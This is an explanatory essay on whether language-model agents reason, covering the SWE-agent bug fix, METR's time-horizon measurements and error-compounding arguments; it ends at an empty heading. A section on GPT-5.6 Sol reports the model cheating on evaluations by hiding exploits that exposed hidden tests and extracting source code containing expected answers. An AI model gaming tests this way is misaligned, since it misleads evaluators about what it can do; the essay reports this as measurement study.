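# Whether success on long tasks and real software issues shows that language models reason

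## The pattern-matching thesis and what would count against it

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. They answer a prompt one token at a time. Models now write proofs, plans and computer programs this way, and researchers disagree about whether doing so involves reasoning. Some hold that models reason at least some of the time, meaning that they work out results from the facts of the problem. Others defend the pattern-matching thesis, which holds that models complete patterns they learned in training and do not reason.

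Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) described the science of AI reasoning as far from settled, two months after a general-purpose OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Much of the older evidence comes from short puzzles and school arithmetic, which a model answers in one attempt. Newer evidence comes from AI agents, which work through many steps on real software. Whether the agents' successes bear on the thesis depends on what the thesis claims and on how surprising those successes would be if it were true.

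### One bug, from report to repair

A user of requests, a popular Python library for fetching web pages, reported a bug. Another program was passing the library the word GET as raw bytes, which Python writes as b'GET'. The library converted this to the literal text "b'GET'", including the b and the quotation marks, and the server returned a "not found" error. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave the report and a copy of the library's code to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and published the whole run.

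The model first searched for sessions.py, a file the user had mentioned, and found two copies. It wrote that one was probably a by-product of packaging, then opened the other. The file had 671 lines and the viewer displayed 100 at a time, so the model searched inside it for the conversion function named in the report and found the call on line 428. Just above that call, it inserted code to decode the method to ordinary text if it was a bytes object. It then wrote and ran a short script that sent a request with a bytes method, and got back status 200, meaning success. It deleted the script and submitted the change. Yang and colleagues ran the unit tests for the issue, and the change passed.

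A language model on its own only produces text. In this run, an ordinary program around the model carried out each command, returned the output, shortened old output to save space and ended the session. Engineers call such a program a scaffold or a harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs them, but notes that usage varies. The difference doesn't affect the dispute about reasoning. An agent is the model and the scaffold together, acting, receiving the results and acting again. A test of an agent therefore measures both at once, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

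A verifier is anything outside the model that checks its output. A syntax checker in the editor would have rejected a malformed edit. The Python interpreter ran the model's script and returned a result. Both gave feedback during the work, whereas the unit tests gave it only at the end.

The scaffold's prompt advised the model to reproduce a bug before fixing it and to rerun the reproduction afterwards. It also contained a worked demonstration from another library whose last steps, as in the requests run, were to run the script, delete it and submit. People had therefore supplied the outline, but not the file, the line or the repair. The model also departed from the advice by writing its script only after making the edit, so it never saw the bug occur. The 200 status therefore does not prove that the edit made the difference, and the evidence for that has to come from the unit tests.

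### Recall, templates and outside help

The simplest form of the thesis, the recall version, is that the model retrieves stored solutions and makes small edits to them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes memorization similarly, as replaying learned patterns when a similar input arrives. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) suggests that apparent reasoning may be retrieval of responses seen in training, cued by surface features.

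The best-known defender of the pattern-matching thesis is Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) calls what models do "universal approximate retrieval". He argues that a model rebuilds a completion word by word, mixing sources as it goes, and has trouble memorizing anything exactly, unlike a database that returns stored records unchanged.

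His group designed a test to distinguish retrieval from planning. GPT-4 had reached about 30% accuracy on Blocks World, a standard problem in which a planner must stack blocks in a required order. The researchers then disguised the names of the objects and actions without changing the logic. GPT-4's accuracy plummeted, while conventional planning programs still solved the problems easily. This is good evidence about GPT-4, a model from 2023. The same test can be used on any model, but the GPT-4 result doesn't show how later models would perform.

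The recall version of the thesis is plausible for the requests bug, because the maintainers had published their own fix and it could have been in the model's training data. But their fix called an existing helper function, while GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new check, even though the helper's name appeared in the part of the file it had displayed. This difference is weak evidence against word-for-word copying and almost no evidence against retrieval with edits.

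Other skeptics think that models store something more general than answers. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study of mathematical reasoning, concludes that models probably search for the closest training data and can match fairly abstract steps, which goes beyond memorizing words but falls short of formal reasoning. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle benchmark, states this view most clearly. In the text reposted as *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, he uses solving the equation ax + b = c as an example. A student who has learned the procedure can recall it and fill in the numbers, while one who knows only the four arithmetic operations has to work out a procedure on the spot. Chollet grants that models can apply a stored procedure, though unreliably, but denies that they can work out a new one on their own.

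Chollet defended the distinction in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Patel raised a school benchmark problem about the ages of 30 students, which takes several fractions and a subtraction to solve. Models got nearly all such problems right. Chollet replied that a finite stock of memorized reasoning patterns is enough for the whole benchmark. Patel asked why it should matter whether a problem is new if training covers everything. Chollet answered that no training set can cover a world that keeps changing. He said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts on the fly to a task that is truly novel relative to its training data.

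Each bug is new in its details, but the procedure of finding the file, changing a line and running a test is very familiar. Success on an unseen bug is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that models recall memorized solutions than against the claim that they apply memorized templates. Strong evidence against the template claim would be success on a task that departs from the stock procedures, and Chollet and his critics disagree about how far it must depart.

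According to the last version of the thesis, the assisted one, the model only makes proposals, and any reasoning the system shows comes from the surrounding program, tools and tests. Chollet accepted this possibility when he allowed that a search process containing a language model could build new programs. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that models cannot plan or check their own plans unaided and should work with external verifiers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a related claim about the program around Claude Code, a commercial coding agent.

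Each version of the thesis can be tested because it predicts a particular failure. If the model relies only on recall, its performance should collapse on new or disguised problems. If it only applies templates, it should fail where no stock procedure fits. If the reasoning comes from the scaffold, the model should perform very poorly with a minimal one.

The word "pattern" can be used so broadly that the pattern-matching thesis rules nothing out. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that a large enough model can acquire a fairly general pattern-completion mechanism that can solve reasoning problems, though without any guarantee that each step preserves truth. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people, too, handle everyday causal problems mostly by matching patterns. Both may be right, but if "deriving what follows from these facts" counts as one more pattern,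 the thesis and its rival predict the same behavior, and agents' performance cannot help decide between them.

### What counts as reasoning

Definitions of reasoning in the literature are loose. Højer (2025) surveys them in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* and finds that most amount to thinking about something logically and systematically, which gives an experimenter little to measure. A more usable definition for judging agents is that reasoning means deriving intermediate results from the particulars of a problem and using them in later steps, in a way that still works when the problem's surface form changes. In the requests run, "the faulty call is on line 428" was an intermediate result, and the edit depended on it. A single run cannot show whether the agent would have done as well if the files and functions had been renamed.

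Højer gives the last clause of that definition a mathematical form. He treats a model as a function κ that takes a context x and returns a probability for every possible next token. Let t be any change to the context that preserves its logic. The model is approximately stable under such changes if

distance( κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x)) ) ≤ ε

for every t, where the distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. A second condition concerns rules of inference such as modus ponens (from "if A then B" and "A", conclude "B"). Whenever y follows from x by the rule, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ. Small values of ε and δ mean behavior close to that of a consistent reasoner.

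Taken literally, the first condition is too strict. If a change renames a variable, the correct next token may be the new name, so even a perfect reasoner's next-token distribution would shift. In practice, experimenters check whether the answer is still correct after the change. For agents, the equivalent test is whether the success rate drops.

Højer would not accept a good score as proof of reasoning. He writes that it would only illustrate the stability of the function. This is close to a broader view that no behavior could show understanding. The classic source of that view is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980 in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters and produces fluent replies without understanding them. Enterprise AI World's *LLMs Do Not Reason Like Humans, But They Can Deliver Reasoning-Like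 Performance* takes a similar but milder position. It separates performance from process and notes that models form no intentions and bear no responsibility for their arguments.

That view may be correct, but no agent result can test it. Someone who holds it expects a machine that lacks understanding to behave exactly like one that has it, so neither a successful repair nor a failed one is evidence about the view. Højer cites models' logical inconsistencies, but to support the narrower claim that nothing in their training guarantees consistency. Experiments can test how consistent the models are.

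### When a success is evidence

A result favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Kambhampati illustrates this with the old job-interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first time an interviewer asked it, a good answer may have revealed analytical skill. Now a good answer mostly reveals that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, so it no longer helps the interviewer identify who can think analytically.

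The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent has a 0.8 chance of completing some task if its model reasons and a 0.1 chance if the model only matches patterns. If the agent succeeds, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. A reader who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the odds at 8 to 1 for reasoning. A reader who started with odds of 1 to 9 for reasoning should now put them at 8 to 9, close to even.

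A skeptic can object that the scaffold did the work. Suppose that, if the thesis is true, there is a 0.3 chance that this scaffold can carry the task, and that the agent then succeeds with probability 0.7. In the remaining 0.7 of cases the scaffold is no such help and the chance of success stays at 0.1. Under the thesis the total probability of success becomes

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.21 + 0.07 = 0.28,

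and the ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9. The objection has cost the evidence much of its force without cancelling it. With these figures it never could: even a skeptic who was certain in advance that the scaffold could carry the task would face a ratio of 0.8 / 0.7, slightly above 1.

Under this objection, the case in which the scaffold produced the success contributes 0.21 of the 0.28. Anyone who still holds the thesis after seeing the success should therefore be 75% confident in that explanation, and an experimenter can test it by varying the scaffold.

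Yang and colleagues varied the scaffold while keeping the model fixed. On 300 bug reports from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% when a search program chose the files and the model had to write its fix in one attempt. It solved 11.00% with a plain command shell and 18.00% with the full SWE-agent scaffold. Removing the worked demonstration from the full scaffold lowered the score only to 16.3%. A reasoner and a pattern-matcher would both do better once they could open the right file and run the code, so the improvement does little to show which one the model is.

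A thin scaffold separates them better, because it leaves less room for reasoning outside the model. Members of the same team later built *mini-swe-agent*, whose core is about 100 lines of code and whose only tool is a command shell. They report that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified with it. SWE-bench Verified is a different selection of issues from the 300 above, so the scores are not directly comparable, and the model's having memorized the benchmark could also explain the result. Still, the score makes it hard to believe that an elaborate scaffold is necessary.

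To continue the invented example, suppose an experimenter gives the agent a fresh task and such a bare scaffold. Suppose also that the chance of success is 0.7 if the model reasons and 0.1 if it does not, since the scaffold gives it little help. A success multiplies the earlier ratio of 2.9 by 7, for a combined ratio of about 20. A failure multiplies it by 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, which brings the evidence back to roughly even.

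In real cases, nobody knows the true probabilities. Ten repairs in one code library are also not ten independent results, because whatever helped with the first probably helped with the rest, so multiplying their ratios would badly overstate the case. A skeptic may also combine several explanations, such as a scaffold, a remembered solution and repeated attempts, until success is almost as likely under the thesis as under its rival. The ratio is then close to 1, and only experiments that remove those aids can raise it.

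### Fair and unfair rescues

Adding an explanation to save a theory can be legitimate. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and proposed an unseen planet. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune near that position. Karl Popper accepted such additions if they left the theory at least as open to refutation as before. Imre Lakatos also required a modified theory to predict new facts, and at least some of those predictions to turn out right. He called a theory "degenerating" if its defenders only ever changed it to fit the last surprise.

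An added explanation for an agent's success is fair if its supporters stated it before the result, or if it makes a prediction that hasn't been tested. Crediting outside checks meets the first condition, because Kambhampati noted in 2024 that an interpreter can detect syntax errors in a model's code, when SWE-agent solved only about one in eight issues on the full benchmark. Crediting the scaffold meets the second, because it predicts that the agent will fail without the scaffold.

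Believers in machine reasoning have to meet the same standard. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus describes reasoning models, which generate long intermediate text before they answer, as attempts to rescue language models from their inherent limitations. Defenders also explain away failures. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper, reported that such models collapse on harder puzzles. A reply attributed the collapse to limits on output length and to puzzles that had no solution. That explanation is fair because it can be tested. If it is right, the collapse should disappear when the models have room to answer and every puzzle is solvable.

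Chollet's description of school arithmetic as a memorization benchmark also needs to be testable. If he can apply it to any test that models come to pass, no high score could count against it. It becomes a serious claim once someone specifies, before running the experiment, a change to the problems that would make a model with only templates fail.

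## METR's measurements of how long a task agents can finish

METR, a research non-profit, rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. It measures length by how long a task takes people, not how long the agent takes. By this measure, the best agents went from tasks of about four minutes in 2023 to about twelve hours in early 2026. This increase is evidence about reasoning only if tasks that take people longer also require more reasoning, which depends on what the tasks are and how METR timed them.

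### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the working time it takes a skilled human.

METR began with 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster by writing code for a graphics chip. A program scores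 every task.

Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks. The professionals worked in the same environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for working quickly. The researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. This is the nth root of the product of n completion times, so one very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. If nobody had a valid successful attempt, the researchers estimated the length.

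Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Most models ran in a basic scaffold that let them execute Python code and shell commands. Kwa and colleagues scored each run as a success or a failure and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

p(success) = σ( β · (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR fits h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

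The same formula gives the odds of success as (h/t)^β. For example, an agent with a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 has odds of 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task, an 80% chance of success, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. On a four-hour task, its odds are 1 to 4, a 20% chance. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

### From four minutes to half a day

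METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and measured 14 models on it. Five of the January estimates show the rise:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
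| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

In March 2026 METR corrected a penalty term in its curve fitting that had made every curve slightly too shallow. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less, so the horizons in the last rows of the table are somewhat too high. With the corrected method, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes.

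On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph of time horizons, at 16 hours or more. Since that day, METR has warned on the graph's page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The page listed no newer model in mid-August. In an October statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the graph as having ended with Mythos.

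METR had run short of long tasks. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none above 30 hours, and METR has measured human times for only five of the 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite "nearly saturated". With so few long tasks, small choices can change the results a great deal. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the figure for Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering tasks.

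In another check, METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, which had sometimes failed very easy tasks. Oddly, this lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The formula has only two parameters, so failures on easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

The human completion times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The times for the longest tasks in the suite are probably too high, since the highest values in noisy data are usually overestimates. Correcting for this might shorten the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though METR considers anything from no reduction to 60% possible.

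Even the largest of these corrections leaves Opus 4.6 with a horizon of several hours, and whether the figure is seven hours or twelve makes little difference to the dispute about reasoning. The runs in which a model didn't do the task at all matter more to that dispute.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the runs that cheated

In a June evaluation, METR (2026) gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid exploits that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

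METR normally marks a cheating run as a failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards the cheating runs, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours.

The three figures differ so much because the horizon is where the fitted curve crosses 50%, which for a strong model is close to or beyond the length of the longest tasks in the suite. A few results on those tasks therefore largely determine the estimate. If the cheating runs count as successes, the curve stays above 50% throughout the data, and the formula extrapolates to about nine times the length of the longest task. Discarding the runs leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data, so there is almost nothing to constrain the curve. METR regards none of the three figures as a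 robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believes the model is not significantly ahead of its rivals.

Only the 11.3-hour figure excludes successes that METR judged illegitimate. Finding a way to expose hidden tests may itself take several steps of inference, but a model that reads the expected answer skips the steps that made the task long. A weaker form of this doubt applies to every model on the graph, because METR can only mark down the cheating it finds. It searches the runs by hand, with keywords and with language models, and several people review whatever is flagged.

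### Why a long task need not be a deep one

People spend part of their time on these tasks on things other than reasoning. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic). A model reads the instructions in seconds and has often learned such facts in training, so the task length it is credited with includes minutes for which it did no reasoning.

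Familiarity with the code can matter even more. Kwa and colleagues timed people on five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One issue only required adding simple comments to ten Python files. It took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never completed it in about 30 attempts. Measured by the contractor's time, this was a task of an hour and a half, but it required hardly any inference.

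Outside METR's suite, tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which fits a hazard-rate model to the METR data, notes that AI struggles with some tasks people do very quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, and quickly does others that would take people extremely long. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that on a benchmark of simple computer use, people scored about 73%, with a median time of under two minutes, while the best AI systems in 2025 scored a little over 40%. Yet AI systems could already find facts quickly in texts that would take most people days to read.

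Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task in METR's suite from the agents' own successes and failures, then compared it with the time humans took. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the early rise in horizon from GPT-4 onward was within this flat range. The later rise, from one hour to twelve, was above it and so reflects success on tasks that earlier agents found harder. A lack of reasoning is only one possible cause of that difficulty.

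A twelve-hour task might just be 72 familiar ten-minute jobs, and METR tries to exclude the plainest cases of this. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. To finish such a task, an agent has to use earlier results in later steps. Each step, such as repairing a single bug, could still be a familiar procedure, so success on long tasks is stronger evidence against the recall version of the thesis than against the template version.

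The failed runs suggest that horizons grew partly because agents got better at using what they had just found out, and not only because they could keep up routine work for longer. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, perhaps because it was failing at harder tasks.

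### Messy tasks and unfamiliar ones

Kwa and colleagues came close to directly testing whether agents fail where no stock procedure fits. They rated each task in the two longer-running parts of the suite on 16 features that make real work "messy", giving one point for each feature the task has. The features include a changing environment, mistakes that cannot be undone, unclear scoring and no way to check an answer along the way. Another is novelty, which they define as an unusual constraint or property that makes the task less routine and is a major source of its difficulty.

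Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by roughly 8%. Both sides of the dispute would expect this, because the features that count as messy make tasks harder for anyone, and the raters chose them partly because they seemed likely to trouble current models. The change over time is more informative. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. If models had only been learning more templates for tidy problems, success rates should have risen more slowly in the messier half.

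However, the tasks in the suite averaged only 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Their analysis also adds the 16 features together, so the 8% penalty can't be attributed to novelty in particular.

Kwa and colleagues ran a small experiment on a task in which an agent had to find a fact in a collection of local documents. They replaced the folder names with random numbers and the file names with meaningless ones. People's time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned "the AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, failed to find them because the file used a slightly different name, and guessed. The reworded question left the name out, so o1 searched more broadly. Because the question's wording changed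 along with the names, this was not a clean test of whether agents still succeed when a task's surface details change. It does show that o1 failed because it relied on a surface cue, and that a task can take people more than twice as long while becoming easier for the agent.

Success on METR's private tasks is better evidence against plain recall. About 85% of the suite is private, meaning that METR has published neither the tasks nor their solutions, so stored solutions are a poor explanation for success on them. Most models score about the same with and without the public tasks. Opus 4.6 is the exception, but its horizon on private tasks alone still exceeds seven hours, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

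It is harder to rule out that models rely on templates learned from similar problems. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so a laboratory could train its models toward them, perhaps without meaning to. It also counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the original suite, the range that mattered most in 2025. Practice on similar problems could therefore have raised the measured time horizons.

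A few tasks are hard to do by template alone. In "symbolic regression", the agent must identify a hidden function from a few observations that it chooses. Kwa and colleagues named it in 2025 as one of the two hardest tasks for models, given its length. On one level of the task, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 83% of its runs. Inferring an unknown rule in this way is close to what skeptics say models cannot do. But this level is one of the public tasks, and a single task is weak evidence.

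### Marcus's objections and the replies

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the graph, alarmed posts spread on Twitter. Marcus responded within days in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He objected that METR tests only software tasks and uses a 50% success threshold.

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin had already called the tasks contrived and unrealistic. He also argued that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. That second criticism matters if the hours are read literally, but it matters much less to whether the models reason. If the people were too slow, METR overestimated the length of every task, but the agents still solved the same tasks.

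The narrow range of tasks is a more serious problem. METR agrees that its horizons apply to software and research tasks. Thomas Kwa wrote in a reply to critics for METR (2026) that horizons are fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models interpret images poorly. METR also reports that horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates. Witkin replied to readers of Transformer that the benchmarks behind that comparison share many of the faults of METR's own.

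A model that could reason only about software would still disprove the claim that models never reason, so the narrow range of METR's tasks doesn't settle the matter in Marcus's favor. But a model that relies on templates should also do best on software, because there is a vast amount of public code to learn from and a computer can mark most exercises. Kwa concedes the second point, writing that anything a program can grade can become a training exercise. Laboratories train models heavily on such exercises, he writes, so it is hard to build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance. If the template version of the thesis is true, success on METR's suite is therefore more likely than success on equally long tasks in a field with few examples and no automatic marking.

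Marcus stressed in a post that METR's graph shows 50% success, "Not 100 or 99 or even 90", and that reliability has been the key problem with generative AI. METR answers that the trend looks much the same at 80%. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

The length of the 80% horizon is disputed. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that METR's figures are roughly ten times too high because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. But when METR checked other curves a month later, it got 80% horizons for recent models up to twice as long as the ones it had published. Marcus's complaint about reliability holds either way, since by all of these estimates agents are dependable only on tasks far shorter than the headline figure.

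An agent with a 50% success rate mostly succeeds consistently on some tasks and fails consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. In 83% of agent-task pairs, all the runs ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent.

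The use of a 50% success threshold is a weak argument against reasoning in agents, though the threshold matters to someone who wants to hand over work. Lucky guesses don't produce a working program for an eight-hour task in every run. The professionals METR hired also failed often, and that doesn't show they weren't reasoning. Measured the same way as the agents, they had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, although Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early.

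The graph cannot show whether agents reach the reliability Marcus asks for. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no scoring errors, but METR has only 228 tasks in total.

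## Why small errors were expected to stop long tasks

In a debate at New York University in March 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that language models were bound to fail on long outputs. He said that each token a model writes has some probability e of leaving the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

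PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes the slide, including its condition "assuming independence of errors". A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces a Twitter thread in which LeCun also made the argument. He accepted that training could make e smaller but denied that it could eliminate the problem. He wrote that a real solution would require models that don't generate text token by token.

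The same arithmetic applies to an agent that works in steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single failure ruins the run, a run of H steps succeeds with probability p^H. The length at which the chance of success falls to 50% is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

At 99% accuracy per step, H is about 69 steps. At 99.9% it is about 693, and at 99.99% about 6,930. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, are optimistic because, by this formula, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single steps but makes the feasible tasks ten times as long. The model can achieve this by making fewer errors, without any new kind of ability.

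The formula doesn't depend on how the model gets a step right. It applies to a model that works out each step, a model that retrieves each step, and a person who adds up a thousand figures without checking. If agents complete runs that the formula rules out, its assumptions about errors are wrong, but this doesn't yet show that the model reasons.

### When mistakes can be repaired

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind LeCun's formula: the chance of an error is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence is a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). Fridman then asked whether the process might correct itself.

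The assumption that errors are permanent does not hold for agents. An agent that makes a bad edit to a program can run the program, read the error message and change the edit. The bad edit stays in the record of the run, but the final code can still be correct.

Miranda suggests an alternative model in which a run is either on track or off track and can move between the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and an agent off track has a 20% chance of getting back. As the run gets longer, the probability of being on track settles at 0.20 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 95%. With the same 1% error rate and no chance of recovering, a run of 1,000 steps would succeed about four times in 100,000.

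Miranda's post proposes comparing the two models against real success rates but reports no measurements. It does identify the important comparison, between a model writing without feedback and one working with a verifier, such as a program that checks each step of a proof. A skeptic who holds the assisted version of the thesis can accept this and credit the verifier with the recovery. The verifier couldn't get the credit if the model noticed unprompted that a result didn't fit facts it had found earlier. Both kinds of recovery would produce the same success rates.

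### Ord's half-life and his retraction

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, found that METR's data looked much as they would if agents never recovered. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, he proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate. For every minute that a task would take a human, the agent has the same chance of failing, given that it hasn't failed already. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the agent has a half-life, and its half-life equals its 50% time horizon. For a horizon h and a task of length t,

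p(success) = 2^(−t/h).

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. His curves fitted about as well as METR's and needed one parameter instead of two.

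Ord treated the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also noted that people did not follow the same curve. The professionals METR timed had about a 50% success rate at an hour and a half. A constant hazard would leave them with about 0.4% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%.

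In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last. It adds one parameter, k:

p(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. Ord changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have been enough evidence, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains.

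The value of k makes a large difference away from the 50% point. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Value of k | 15-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 66% | 50% | 31% |

For example, the typical agent would succeed on about 20% of four-hour tasks, since 4^0.6 is about 2.3 and 2^(−2.3) is about 0.2. People with the same 50% horizon would do better than agents on long tasks and worse on short ones.

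At high reliability, the estimates depend heavily on the assumed curve. The one-hour agent would reach 99% success on tasks of up to 52 seconds if k were 1, but only up to about three seconds if k were 0.6. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord reports that the logistic gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons.

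### Recovery, or a mixture of easy and hard tasks

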